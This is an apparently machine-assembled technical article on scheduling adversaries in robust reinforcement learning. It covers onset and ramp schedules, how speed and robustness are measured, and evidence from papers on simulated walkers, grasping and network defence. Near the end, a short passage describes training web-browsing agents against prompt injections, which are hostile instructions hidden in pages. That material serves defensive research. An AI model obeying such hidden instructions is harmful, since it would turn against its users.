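# When to introduce the adversary in robust reinforcement learning

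## How adversaries are used in training, and how speed and robustness are measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward that scores the results of its actions. An agent that does well in its training simulator often does badly elsewhere, because a sensor drifts, the real floor is more slippery, or an attacker tampers with its inputs. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that still perform well under such changes. One common method is to train the agent against an adversary, a procedure or second learner that disturbs the agent to lower its reward. The idea comes from control theory. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used it to train deep neural networks, and a good deal of later work builds on that version.

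Anyone who trains an agent with an adversary has to decide when to introduce the adversary and how strong to make it at each point of the run. If it is at full strength from the first step, the agent has to deal with it before it has learned to stand up, but introducing it late leaves the agent little time to learn a defence.

### The parts of a training run

In Walker2d, a standard test task built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, a simulated robot has to walk forward on two legs. It has seven rigid links and six motorised joints, and at every step the agent reads 17 numbers that describe the robot's joint angles and velocities. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns those readings into motor commands. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at walking. Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead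 is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

A value function estimates the value of a state, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines as the expected discounted return from that state onward under a given policy. A Q-function estimates the same return for a state and a first action. A walker that leans too far forward may be collecting plenty of reward, but the value of its state is low because it is about to fall.

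Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead learns from fresh data gathered by the current policy. The difference matters for timing because a buffer preserves whatever the adversary did early on. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) used a buffer of one million steps for runs of one million steps on HalfCheetah, another two-legged simulated runner, so the agent's earliest data stayed in the buffer throughout training.

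A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's initial weights. Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce one robot that walks and another that falls. Pinto and colleagues remark that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2d lead to stable walking.

### Where an adversary can act

**Observations.** The adversary falsifies what the policy reads, such as a robot's joint angles, without directly changing the robot's physical state. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty robust-learning tasks, describes this as a function that takes the true state and gives the agent an altered one. The perturbation budget ε limits the change. In the most common version, no single reading may change by more than ε. Even a small budget can require a different plan, not just more precise control. Nakanishi and colleagues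 give the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. The short bridge is the better route in clear air, but the wide one is better in thick fog.

The adversary can alter the motor command between the policy and the joint, or it can push the body directly. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary apply a two-dimensional force to each of the walker's feet. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes earlier work in which the adversary occasionally takes over the controls. A push can affect the robot in ways that its own motors cannot, so the two kinds of disturbance pose different problems.

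**Dynamics.** The adversary sets physical quantities such as mass, friction or torso length. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that these methods usually hold the quantities fixed within an episode, which avoids overly cautious policies because the agent doesn't have to prepare for physics that changes mid-episode. Choosing the quantities at random instead is called domain randomisation, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses as a non-adversarial comparison. Forces and dynamics overlap in practice. Pinto and colleagues based their method on the premise that errors in a simulator's physics act on the robot like extra forces, and they tested their policies on changed masses and friction as well as on pushes.

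**Opposing players.** The adversary can also be a second agent in the same environment. In one task from Gu and colleagues' benchmark, a robot arm works at a door while another arm gets in its way. Such an opponent has no natural ε. Its strength depends on its skill, so a designer who wants to start with a weak adversary has to make it play worse.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list rewards and the policy itself as targets of attack, but tampering with rewards mostly matters during training, because a finished policy doesn't use them to choose actions. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that earlier methods assume someone has already chosen a sensible set of disturbances, and that an adversary with too much freedom will pick conditions harder than any the agent would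 meet in reality. This warning matters more for timing, because no schedule for introducing the adversary can correct a badly chosen final strength.

### The objective and alternating training

Write π for the agent's policy, ν for the adversary's, and J(π, ν) for the expected discounted return when both act. The aim of training is

max over π, min over ν, of J(π, ν),

where ν ranges over the adversaries that respect the budget ε. The expression works from the inside out. For any given policy, find the adversary that does it the most damage; then choose the policy whose worst case is best. A policy that scores brilliantly in calm conditions and collapses under attack loses to a duller one that keeps walking. The game is zero-sum, since every point of reward for the agent counts as a point lost for the adversary.

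In theory the two sides settle at an equilibrium where neither gains by changing its policy. With neural networks nobody can compute that point directly, so Pinto and colleagues approximate it by alternating training:

1. Both networks start from random weights.
2. The adversary's network stays frozen while the agent trains for a set number of rounds. In each round both act in the simulator, and the algorithm updates only the agent, on its own actions and rewards.
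3. The agent's network stays frozen while the adversary trains in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent can overfit to a fixed one, learning to withstand one particular disturbance but failing under a different one. But an adversary that keeps learning makes training less stable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites findings of instability even in simple linear problems with quadratic costs, and *Taming the Adversary* notes that the adversary may converge before the agent does and then disturb it too aggressively.

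The adversary can therefore be too weak or too strong. At zero strength, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, while Pinto and colleagues observe that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task. The most direct way to adjust the adversary's strength is to change its budget. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the adversary's rationality instead. An adversary that plays purely at random leaves the agent with an ordinary maximisation problem, with some loss of robustness.

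### The basic schedule

Most schedules are variations on a single function of the training step t. Let t₀ be the onset, t₁ the end of the ramp and ε_max the final budget. Then

- ε(t) = 0 for t < t₀;
- ε(t) = ε_max × (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀) for t₀ ≤ t < t₁;
- ε(t) = ε_max for t ≥ t₁.

For HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues train for 1 million steps, with t₀ at 0.1 million, t₁ at 0.8 million and ε_max at 0.15. At 0.45 million steps the ramp is half done, because (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5, and the budget is 0.075. The budget stays at 0.15 for the last fifth of the run. They scale their attacks by each reading's running statistics, so a budget of 0.15 lets an attack move a reading by up to 0.15 of its standard deviation.

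This ramp controls a smoothness penalty, not an adversary that acts on the robot. At each update, the algorithm searches within the current budget for the false observation that would most change the policy's output, and penalises the policy in proportion to that change. The search uses stored data, so the robot never receives the false observation. The formula is the same for an acting adversary, but evidence about one kind of ramp does not necessarily apply to the other.

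Nakanishi and colleagues also started the ramp at 100,000 steps on their three other tasks, although the runs lasted from 500,000 to 3 million steps. The ramp therefore began a fifth of the way through the shortest run and about a thirtieth of the way through the longest. A recommendation to begin "after 100,000 steps" is of little use unless the reader also knows how long the run is and roughly what the agent can do by then.

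Different values of t₀ and t₁ give the main fixed schedules. With t₀ = t₁ = 0, the adversary acts at full strength from the first step. If they are equal but greater than 0, the agent trains without the adversary until that step and then faces it at full strength. If t₁ is later than t₀, the adversary's strength ramps up between them. An adaptive schedule instead sets ε according to the agent's measured progress.

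### What "slower" means

The claim that an early adversary slows learning is incomplete unless it specifies how performance is measured. One agent can score higher than another with no adversary acting (clean return) but lower under attack. The following HalfCheetah results from Nakanishi and colleagues show how much the two scores can differ. VALT-EPS is one of their methods, and ATLA-PPO is an earlier alternating training method.

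| Method | Adversary in training | Environment steps | Clean return | Worst return over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 1M | 10,985 | −51 |
| Robust-SAC | smoothness penalty only | 1M | 6,350 | 2,026 |
| VALT-EPS | worst observations computed from the agent's own Q-function, plus penalty | 1M | 6,027 | 4,647 |
| SAC-PPO | separate learned adversary, plus penalty | 6M | 7,487 | 1,823 |
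| PPO | none | 5M | 5,917 | −128 |
| ATLA-PPO | separate learned adversary, plus penalty | 10M | 5,082 | 3,504 |

Clean return and return under attack can rank the same methods differently. After a million steps, plain SAC ends well above a clean return of 8,000, and VALT-EPS ends well below it. Under the worst attack, however, VALT-EPS reaches 4,000, while SAC scores below zero. Judged by clean return alone, the adversary would seem to have badly hurt learning. The trade-off is sometimes smaller. On Walker2d, the related method VALT-SOFT gave up less than 5% of SAC's clean return and raised the score under the worst attack from 337 to 4,981.

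Neither the table nor the learning curves in the same paper can settle any question of timing. The table compares whole methods, and the curves track only clean return. The attacks came only after training, so the curves don't show when during training the agents became robust.

Four measures between them cover most of what a reader needs.

Convergence speed usually means **steps to a threshold**, the number of environment steps before the agent reaches a stated return. The threshold needs a stated test condition, and a result that holds at one threshold may reverse at a higher one.

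**Share of seeds that fail.** An average can hide a run that failed to learn, and a median hides it completely as long as most runs succeed. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight seeds and attacked the median one. This is reasonable given how much compute their attacks take, but it leaves failed runs out of the robustness scores. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and plotted final return by percentile, so failed runs show up as a low stretch at one end. Each run is worth two percentage points with 50 seeds and 12.5 with eight. In Nakanishi and colleagues' Ant experiment, the difference in failures between a strong early adversary and the usual setting was one seed.

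**Final clean return** is the trained policy's return when nothing disturbs it. Training for robustness can lower this return, which may be the most important measure for a robot that will rarely face disturbances.

**Worst return over several attacks.** Testing against a single attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. Robust-SAC scored 5,837 on HalfCheetah when the attack pushed its actions as far off course as possible, but only 2,026 against a learned adversary. The table uses eight attacks, ranging from random noise to adversaries trained against the frozen policy. For the adversaries trained with PPO, Nakanishi and colleagues did about seventy training runs to find the strongest. A better attacker might still push the worst score lower. The score also covers only one type of disturbance. None of the attacks changes the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, though Pinto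 and colleagues did test such changes.

### Counting the steps

A comparison of speed should charge each method for all the interaction with the environment that it needed:

total steps = clean steps + the agent's steps under attack + the adversary's own training steps.

The adversary's training steps are easy to leave out of the count. SAC-PPO trains its agent for 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, as plain SAC does, so the two would look equally fast on a plot of agent steps. But the adversary uses another 2,048 × 2,441 steps, or about 5 million, which brings the total to 6 million. Despite the extra steps, SAC-PPO's worst score is no better than that of Robust-SAC, which trains no adversary. Counting the adversary's steps also explains why ATLA-PPO needs 10 million steps where PPO needs 5 million. Counts of training iterations can mislead too. Pinto and colleagues trained their method and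 the baseline for the same number of iterations, but an iteration of alternating training includes rounds for both players, so the two may not have had the same amount of experience.

Clean steps count toward the total because the agent learned from them. If a policy trains for 1 million steps without an adversary and then for 200,000 with one, it has used 1.2 million steps, and comparing only the 200,000 with another method's full run from scratch would be unfair. A team that already has a trained walker may reasonably ask only how many extra steps it needs, but that is a different question from how many steps the whole method takes.

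Even a complete count of steps does not include computing time. VALT-EPS needs no extra interaction because it computes worst-case observations from the agent's Q-function, but each observation requires additional gradient calculations. Nakanishi and colleagues found that these took too much computation to run at every step of data collection, so they used random noise instead.

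## Why an early adversary can slow learning

Researchers give five main reasons why an early adversary might slow an agent's learning. The adversary makes rewards rare, learns faster than the agent, keeps changing the problem the agent has to solve, fills the agent's early experience with bad data, and lowers the agent's value estimates. All five are plausible, but they support delaying the adversary only if the harm is worse early in training than late, since otherwise a delay just postpones it.

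The case for delaying the adversary is much stronger if the agent would otherwise get stuck with a poor policy, however long it trains, than if it would only learn more slowly. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes an attack that could tamper with at most 5% of the agent's experiences at each training step. The attack delayed convergence, but the agent still learned the best actions given enough time.

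### Rewards become rare

How much reward an adversary destroys depends on the agent's current skill. In a made-up example, an agent earns a reward only if it takes ten correct steps in a row, and the adversary spoils each step with probability 0.2. If the agent gets a step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10 without the adversary and (0.8p)^10 with it. The average number of attempts needed for one success is 1 divided by the probability of completing the task.

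| Agent | Chance of a correct step | Episodes per success, no adversary | Episodes per success, with adversary | Extra episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.50 | 1,024 | 9,537 | about 8,500 |
| Skilled | 0.95 | 1.7 | 15.6 | about 14 |

With the adversary, both agents need about 9.3 times as many episodes per success (1/0.8^10). This barely affects the skilled agent, but the beginner may never start learning. The delay also depends heavily on the adversary's strength. If it spoils only one step in twenty instead of one in five, the beginner succeeds once in about 1,710 episodes, and the adversary adds only about 8% as many extra episodes.

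The example assumes that a partly correct attempt earns nothing. If the agent earned a point for every correct step, the beginner would average 5 points without the adversary and 4 with it, and could learn from every episode. The MuJoCo walking tasks give a reward at every step, so lost reward probably explains less of the slowdown there than in tasks that give one only at the end. However, a robot that falls over immediately still collects very little reward.

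Evidence from outside robust training suggests that rare success slows learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a language model on problems that gave a reward only when an answer passed every test. When the model rarely succeeded at first, the reward signal was weak and noisy, and training was slow and sometimes went backwards. A 100-step warm-up that gave partial credit for each test passed made the later all-or-nothing training faster and steadier. The experiment had no adversary and sped up learning with a more generous reward, so it supports only the link between rare success and slow learning.

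For a similar reason, *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains simulated humanoid robots to box, begins with an opponent that only stands still. The paper argues that training two novice boxers against each other from scratch is unstable because neither has basic tactical competence. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) likewise warns that too many hard tasks at the start can overwhelm an agent learning to defend a computer network. In that study, agents given the goals in reverse order failed to progress through the curriculum.

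Losing reward is therefore much worse early in training, at least where the reward for success comes all at once. The problem hardly arises in what Schott and colleagues describe as the classical procedure, which starts adversarial training from an agent already trained to convergence. That agent resembles the skilled one in the table.

### The adversary learns faster than the agent

In Pinto and colleagues' alternating training, both networks start from random weights, so at first even an adversary with the full budget hasn't learned to use it. The danger is that it may learn to do so before the agent learns the task, since knocking a robot over takes much less skill than keeping it upright.

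Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the adversary often settles quickly on a worst case that is too hard for the agent to learn from, and that avoiding this takes expert supervision. Song compared several adversarial methods with plain reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that failed, with standard errors, for the plain algorithm and two of the adversarial methods. In RARL, Pinto and colleagues' method, the adversary applies forces to the robot, and in PRMDP it disturbs the agent's actions.

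| Task | Plain algorithm | RARL | PRMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker, random obstacles | 10.2% ± 0.7 | 91.3% ± 3.3 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |
| BipedalWalker, motor failures | 3.6% ± 0.6 | 6.0% ± 2.9 | 2.9% ± 0.4 |
| LunarLander | 5.2% ± 1.2 | 73.6% ± 13.5 | 2.2% ± 0.9 |
| Walker | 4.3% ± 1.0 | 79.0% ± 16.8 | 3.9% ± 1.8 |
| Hopper | 13.0% ± 3.5 | 85.6% ± 9.8 | 12.5% ± 4.7 |

RARL performed very poorly on four of the five tasks, even though Song tried three settings of the adversary's strength and kept the one that worked best overall. PRMDP performed about as well as the plain algorithm or slightly better. So an adversary does not always overwhelm the agent, and what it can disturb seems to matter a great deal.

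These figures are weak evidence about when to introduce the adversary, because Song compared whole methods and did not test whether RARL would recover with a later start. The tests also used random obstacle courses and weakened motors, with no adversary acting, so they do not measure return under attack. Song was promoting a rival method, which had the lowest failure rate on all five tasks. The two BipedalWalker rows use only three seeds per method, compared with ten for the other tasks.

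A smaller experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing the mechanism. Song trained an agent on random obstacle courses chosen only because the agent currently failed them. After training, it failed 24.5% of its tests, compared with 10.2% for an agent trained on ordinary random courses. The experiment had no adversary, but the agent faced only problems it could not yet solve, as it would against an overly successful adversary. The selection continued throughout training, so the result applies to hard problems in general, not specifically to those introduced early.

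An adversary can also overpower an agent that has already learned its task. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked agents learning the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The attacks began when the agents' returns were at or near their best, and altered each observation with a fixed probability. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, returns fell and then recovered as the agents adapted. Behzadan and Munir attributed the delay in recovery to the replay buffer, which needs time to fill with enough attacked frames. At 0.8 and 1.0, the Breakout agents had not recovered by the end of the experiment.

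The experiment had no group that faced attacks from the start, so it can't show whether beginners would have done worse. But it does show that introducing the adversary late doesn't protect learning if the adversary acts too often. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in teams of cooperating agents. Coordinated attacks on several teammates made the teams more robust, but learning deteriorated when the attacks spread to too many teammates.

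An adversary that learns faster than the agent is probably most harmful early in training, when the agent has the most left to learn, whereas an adversary that is too strong does harm at any time.

### The two learners keep changing each other's problem

An agent normally learns in an environment whose rules stay the same. When an adversary learns alongside it, a response that worked earlier may fail against the adversary's new behaviour, and the agent's estimates of future return go out of date. The agent's learning causes the same problems for the adversary, which helps explain why training can be unstable even in simple linear problems.

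The effect is probably strongest early in training, when both policies change fastest. Song argues this about self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. While the opponent is still poorly trained, the agent can exploit its weaknesses and learn tricks that work against no other opponent. In a sumo contest between simulated four-legged robots, for example, agents learned to wave their legs to confuse the opponent instead of pushing it.

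Learning can also become unstable much later, even when the agent has learned a good policy in a long phase without an adversary. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) studied an agent that manages radio channels and transmission power. The agent was already well trained when an adaptive attacker began at step 50,000, and it started retraining in response at step 100,000. The two learners then destabilised each other. The agent's policy and data rate began to oscillate, and the agent collapsed after step 600,000. In another simulation, the collapse began only at step 1,550,000.

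*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) found a milder pattern in agents that steer wind turbines while an adversary falsifies their sensor readings. With self-play, performance dipped after the first iteration and slowly recovered. In two other training schemes, the adversaries forgot what they had learned, and later versions disrupted an expert controller less than the first version had. An adversary may therefore weaken during training even if its budget never changes, so designers may be wrong to assume that it starts weak and grows stronger.

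Constant change in the problem may not be the main reason an early adversary does harm. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) tested adversaries that could only add messages to the agent's observations and had no power over the environment itself. One was trained in advance to lower the agent's average reward over the whole of training. Another, in the style of RARL, kept learning alongside the agent and so kept changing the problem. The RARL-style adversary did less harm, which the paper attributes to its failure to account for how the agent's policy would develop over time. The paper hypothesizes that the adversary trained in advance caused interference, where learning one thing spoils another.

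*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes another remedy, which is to have the two sides learn on separate timescales without changing when the adversary starts. When one side learns much more slowly than the other, the faster one faces an almost fixed opponent and has time to adapt before the problem changes again. The paper proves that its version converges to the most robust policy under mild conditions. If those conditions held in practice, the moving-target problem would be a reason to adjust how fast each side learns, but would give little reason to change when the adversary starts.

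### Early data leads to a poor local solution

An agent collects its own training data, so a poor early policy can perpetuate itself. Suppose a four-legged robot falls whenever it tries to walk under attack, and gets slightly more reward by shuffling on the spot. Its new data then consist mostly of shuffling, so it never learns that walking would bring more reward. Researchers call such a policy a local optimum, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though a much better policy exists. The robot in this example stops improving because of the data it collects, but the robust objective can also have low-return regions where learning gets stuck.

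The experiment that bears most directly on this idea is one that Nakanishi and colleagues ran on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot whose policy reads 111 numbers at each step. They used VALT-SOFT, the method in which a neural network imitates the worst false observations according to the agent's own value estimates. The adversary picks a false observation, within the budget, with probability proportional to

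exp(−V/α),

where V is the estimated value for the agent if it acts on that observation, and α is the adversary temperature. A high temperature flattens the differences. Take two false observations whose values differ by 40, in a task where discounted returns are typically 300 to 500. At α = 4 the adversary picks the more harmful one about 22,000 times as often as the other (e^10). At α = 1,000 it picks it only 1.04 times as often, which is practically random noise.

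Each run lasted 3 million steps, and each setting had eight seeds. The usual setting applied the adversary to half of the agent's data collection, at a constant temperature of 4. A second setting applied it to all data collection at the same constant temperature. A third also applied it to all data collection, but lowered the temperature from 1,000 to 4 over the first 2.7 million steps. When the adversary acted throughout data collection at a constant temperature, 3 of the 8 runs settled on poor policies, compared with a typical 2 of 8. When the temperature fell gradually, learning was stable in all 8 runs.

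The following table gives the scores, including a setting in which the adversary took no part in data collection.

| Share of data gathered under attack | Temperature | Clean return | Worst return over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 throughout | 6,062 ± 1,450 | 40 ± 108 |
| Half | 4 throughout | 6,719 ± 66 | 2,757 ± 1,297 |
| All | 4 throughout | 6,069 ± 408 | 2,908 ± 1,374 |
| All | 1,000 falling to 4 | 6,420 ± 91 | 3,022 ± 2,289 |

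Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the full adversary did worse because the agent gathered data under strong attack before it had learned to behave reasonably, which made it more likely to get stuck. They call this explanation "likely", but it remains a conjecture.

The difference in failures is one seed, which is very weak evidence. If five of the sixteen runs were going to fail regardless of the adversary, one group of eight would have at least three of those failures, because five can't be split evenly. The contrast between three failures and none is stronger, but if three of sixteen runs were going to fail regardless, all three would land in the constant-temperature group by chance one time in ten.

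The settings also differ in more than their early data. The comparison between 3 of 8 and 2 of 8 is between attacking all of the data and attacking half of it for the entire run, so the damage could have happened at any stage. The falling temperature is a better test of timing, but the same adversary also enters the updates of the value estimates and the policy. A higher temperature weakens the adversary there too, so the improvement may not come from better data at all. If the temperature fell linearly, it would still have been above 100 at 2.4 million steps, and the agent would have faced something close to random noise for most of its training.

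The robustness scores show no clear difference between the two full-adversary settings. The worst return was 114 higher with the falling temperature, but the standard error of that difference is about 600. The falling temperature did better under five attacks and worse under three. The ± figures are standard deviations over twenty test episodes of the median policy, so they leave out variation between seeds. The clean returns differ more clearly, but they also come from only one policy per setting.

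The first row of the table stands out. When the agent gathered all its data without the adversary, its worst return was 40, even though its updates and the smoothness penalty still assumed an adversary. Leaving the adversary out of the data for the entire run harmed robustness far more than any harm done by including it early.

The harm from an early adversary also depends on the task. Nakanishi and colleagues describe HalfCheetah as less prone to collapse, and they attacked all of its data from the start. In runs without the smoothness penalty, as the attacked share rose from none to half to all, clean return fell from 9,083 to 7,782 to 6,100, while the worst return rose from 1,290 to 2,660 to 3,329. The agent traded clean return for robustness rather than getting stuck.

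If early data can trap an agent, calm early data can presumably do so as well. The network defence study mentioned earlier, *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, found that agents trained at first only against unusual opponents, such as an attacker that does nothing, could learn policies that failed against ordinary attackers. The agents then cycled between promotion to harder tasks and demotion from them. The paper therefore recommends mixing the unusual opponents in throughout training. Song gives a more general reason for caution about delay, since new skills become harder to learn as an agent approaches convergence. An agent starting from random weights could learn scenarios that an already trained agent consistently failed.

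### Value estimates become too pessimistic

Many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value toward a target, which is the current reward plus γ times their estimate of the next state's value. If an algorithm assumes that an adversary will choose the worst observation at the next state, every target is a little lower, and the next updates build on the lowered values.

An illustration, again not from a source, shows how quickly this adds up. If an agent earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, the true value of staying on course is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the assumed adversary lowers the estimated value of the next state by 0.5 at every update, the estimate V settles where V = 1 + 0.99(V − 0.5), which gives 50.5, about half the true value.

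Some pessimism is useful, because a robust agent should prefer states where an attack does little damage. It becomes a problem when the value estimates fall faster than the policy learns to cope with the attack. Nakanishi and colleagues showed this with an ablation on Ant, run without the smoothness penalty. Their methods assume an adversary twice in each update, once to estimate values and once to improve the policy, and they removed each assumption in turn to see its effect.

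| Method | Adversary assumed in | Clean return | Worst return over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS | both | 6,251 ± 1,802 | 741 ± 874 |
| VALT-EPS | policy improvement only | 6,318 ± 1,681 | 1,128 ± 1,102 |
| VALT-EPS | value estimate only | 3 ± 3 | −10 ± 5 |
| VALT-SOFT | both | 3,293 ± 1,703 | 74 ± 71 |
| VALT-SOFT | policy improvement only | 4,917 ± 1,495 | 157 ± 110 |
| VALT-SOFT | value estimate only | 993 ± 773 | −795 ± 614 |

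When the adversary was included only in the value estimate, training collapsed in both methods, and the agents could hardly walk even in calm conditions. The paper's hypothesis is that the adversary learned to use the agent's value function to find difficult observations, while the policy was never trained against them, so the value estimates kept falling. Unlike the one-seed difference on the same robot, a fall from 6,251 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance. Dropping the adversary from the value estimate did no harm in these runs, but with the smoothness penalty on, it lowered VALT-SOFT's worst return from 2,757 to 1,398. This fits the idea that a robust agent needs some pessimism.

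*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), an earlier paper on closely related methods, found the same collapse on Ant but only minimal differences on Hopper and Walker2d. It attributes the contrast to Ant's much larger set of observations and larger perturbations, which together can leave the policy unable to produce sensible actions.

The pessimism also appeared without an early adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues adapted WocaR, a method that keeps a separate estimate of the worst-case value, and raised its attack strength gradually from zero. The agents learned well at first but deteriorated on all four tasks as the attacks grew stronger, so the gradual start delayed the decline without preventing it. The researchers suspect the same mismatch as in the ablation, because the policy update again assumed no adversary. When they trained SAC-PPO with the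 adversary present in all data collection, they found the agent too pessimistic to make proper progress, especially on Ant. When they removed the adversary entirely, the agent was too optimistic. They settled on using the adversary in half of the data collection throughout training, which changed the amount of exposure but not its timing.

Sudden changes in the adversary's strength may also matter more than early ones. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trained drones to avoid one another while the adversary's strength rose in stages. Steps of 0.25 gave the highest and most stable rewards against an unfamiliar attack that faked position signals. With steps of 1.0 or 2.0, the value estimates collapsed into overly cautious solutions. An agent that trains without an adversary for half its run and then meets one at full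 strength faces the largest possible step, so a late introduction could cause the excessive caution it was meant to prevent.

### Experiments that change only the onset

To test this directly, one could train identical agents against identical adversaries and vary only the step at which the adversary starts. No published experiment seems to have done this for robust training.

The closest evidence comes from computer security. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who corrupt an agent by tampering with its training, and examines how the timing of the first tampering affects the agent's normal performance. When tampering began at the first step, performance on Hopper's normal task stayed near zero throughout training. The paper's own method delays tampering until a statistical test finds that the agent's normal performance has stopped improving. Agents trained that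 way did the normal task almost as well as agents trained without tampering.

This result agrees with the view that a beginner's learning is easier to disrupt than a trained agent's. But the method refined the tampering in other ways too, so the later start may not account for the whole difference. The tampering also included false rewards, which teach the agent to do the wrong thing, whereas an adversary in robust training makes the right thing harder to do. Li and colleagues had no reason to measure whether the agent became more robust. Their result therefore supports a delay to protect clean return, but it doesn't show how much robustness the agent would lose by waiting.

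Even a well-designed experiment would have trouble isolating the effect of onset timing. In a run of fixed length, an adversary that starts halfway through acts for half as long as one present from the start, so a better clean return might come from less exposure rather than better timing. Extending the run would equalise the exposure but give the late-onset agent more training in total. An experiment could run both versions and check whether their results agree.

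One comparison in *AdvSim2Real* (2026) varied more than the timing of the adversary. The study trained web-browsing agents against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the pages that an agent reads. Some agents faced the adversaries after an earlier training stage, while others started from the untrained base model and faced the same three adversaries for the same number of rounds. The agents without the earlier stage also lacked its effect on the choice of training tasks, and the two groups used different amounts of computation. The paper therefore describes this as a comparison of two complete training pipelines.

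## Training without an adversary first

The simplest way to protect an untrained agent is to leave the adversary out until the agent can do its task. During this clean phase, the agent trains in the ordinary simulator. The adversary then starts, usually at full strength, and the training that follows is called adversarial fine-tuning.

The best argument for training without an adversary first is that an agent learns very little from an attack until it has some reward to lose. In the ten-step example, the adversary added far more episodes to a beginner's training than to a skilled agent's. Once a robot can walk, a push that nearly topples it lowers a return that would otherwise have been high, and the learning algorithm can use that difference. The adversary also learns more from a competent opponent. If the robot falls over by itself, a good push and a useless one end in the same fall, so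 the adversary can't learn which pushes do damage.

Starting with a clean phase also reduces the total number of training steps when the adversary is a second learner. Suppose an agent needs 2 million steps, and the adversary takes one training step for each step the agent trains against it. With the adversary present throughout, the total is 4 million steps. If the agent's first million steps are clean, the total is 3 million. An adversary computed from the agent's own networks needs no extra steps, but a clean phase still saves the time spent computing each attack.

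These arguments concern speed and cost. They don't show that the agent ends up as robust as one that faced the adversary all along.

### The procedure and the switch point

Details differ between studies, but the procedure usually runs like this:

1. Train the agent with an ordinary algorithm and no adversary.
2. Stop at the switch point and save the agent's networks.
3. Prepare the adversary. A learned adversary trains against the frozen agent. Other methods search for damaging disturbances in advance, or compute them from the agent's value function as training goes on.
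4. Resume the agent's training from the saved networks, with the adversary acting all or part of the time.
5. If the adversary is a learner, update it from time to time.
6. Test the finished policy both without an adversary and under several attacks.

Step 4 involves choosing what to carry over from training without the adversary. The policy is always kept because it contains the learned skills. The value function was learned without an adversary, so it will be too optimistic once the adversary acts, and the replay buffer is full of steps taken without interference.

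Most studies fix the switch point in advance, at a round number of steps. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, chose it automatically for image classifiers. They switched when the current training loss was within a set percentage of its average over a set number of previous epochs (passes through the training images), which means that the loss had stopped falling.

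A similar rule for reinforcement learning would introduce the adversary once the clean return plateaus. It would also need to require a minimum return, because a robot that settles into shuffling on the spot can plateau without ever learning to walk.

### Early uses in grasping and driving

*Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) introduced the adversary only after an initial period of training without one, a year before the alternating method in which both networks start from random weights. The task was to teach a two-armed Baxter robot to pick up objects from a table. A neural network took patches of a camera image as input and estimated the chance of a successful grasp at each of 18 angles. It first learned from 40,000 grasps with no adversary. The adversary, which could shake the gripper in 15 ways, was then trained on the results of random shakes. After that,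 the two networks trained together.

Adding the adversary changed how grasps were scored. In the clean phase, any grasp that held the object scored 1. Afterwards, it scored 1 − αp, where p is the adversary's estimate of the probability that its best shake would dislodge the object, and α sets the weight of that penalty. With α = 1, a grasp with an estimated 80% chance of failing scores 0.2. The network therefore learned to favor firm grasps over weak ones that happened to hold.

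In tests on ten unfamiliar objects with a weak grip, a network trained without an adversary succeeded in 47% of attempts. Three rounds of training against the shaking adversary raised this to 58%, and further training against an adversary that used the other arm to snatch the object raised it to 65%. At full grip, the figures were 68%, 80% and 82%. Each figure is based on 100 attempts, so 80% and 82% are practically the same. The network trained without an adversary had about 16,000 extra ordinary grasps, so the gain doesn't come from more data alone.

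These tests had no adversary, so the improvement they show is in ordinary grasping. No network was trained against the adversary from the beginning. Each attempt was also a single decision, so a bad early policy could not confine the robot to a small part of the task, as it can in walking, where the robot's next position depends on its last step.

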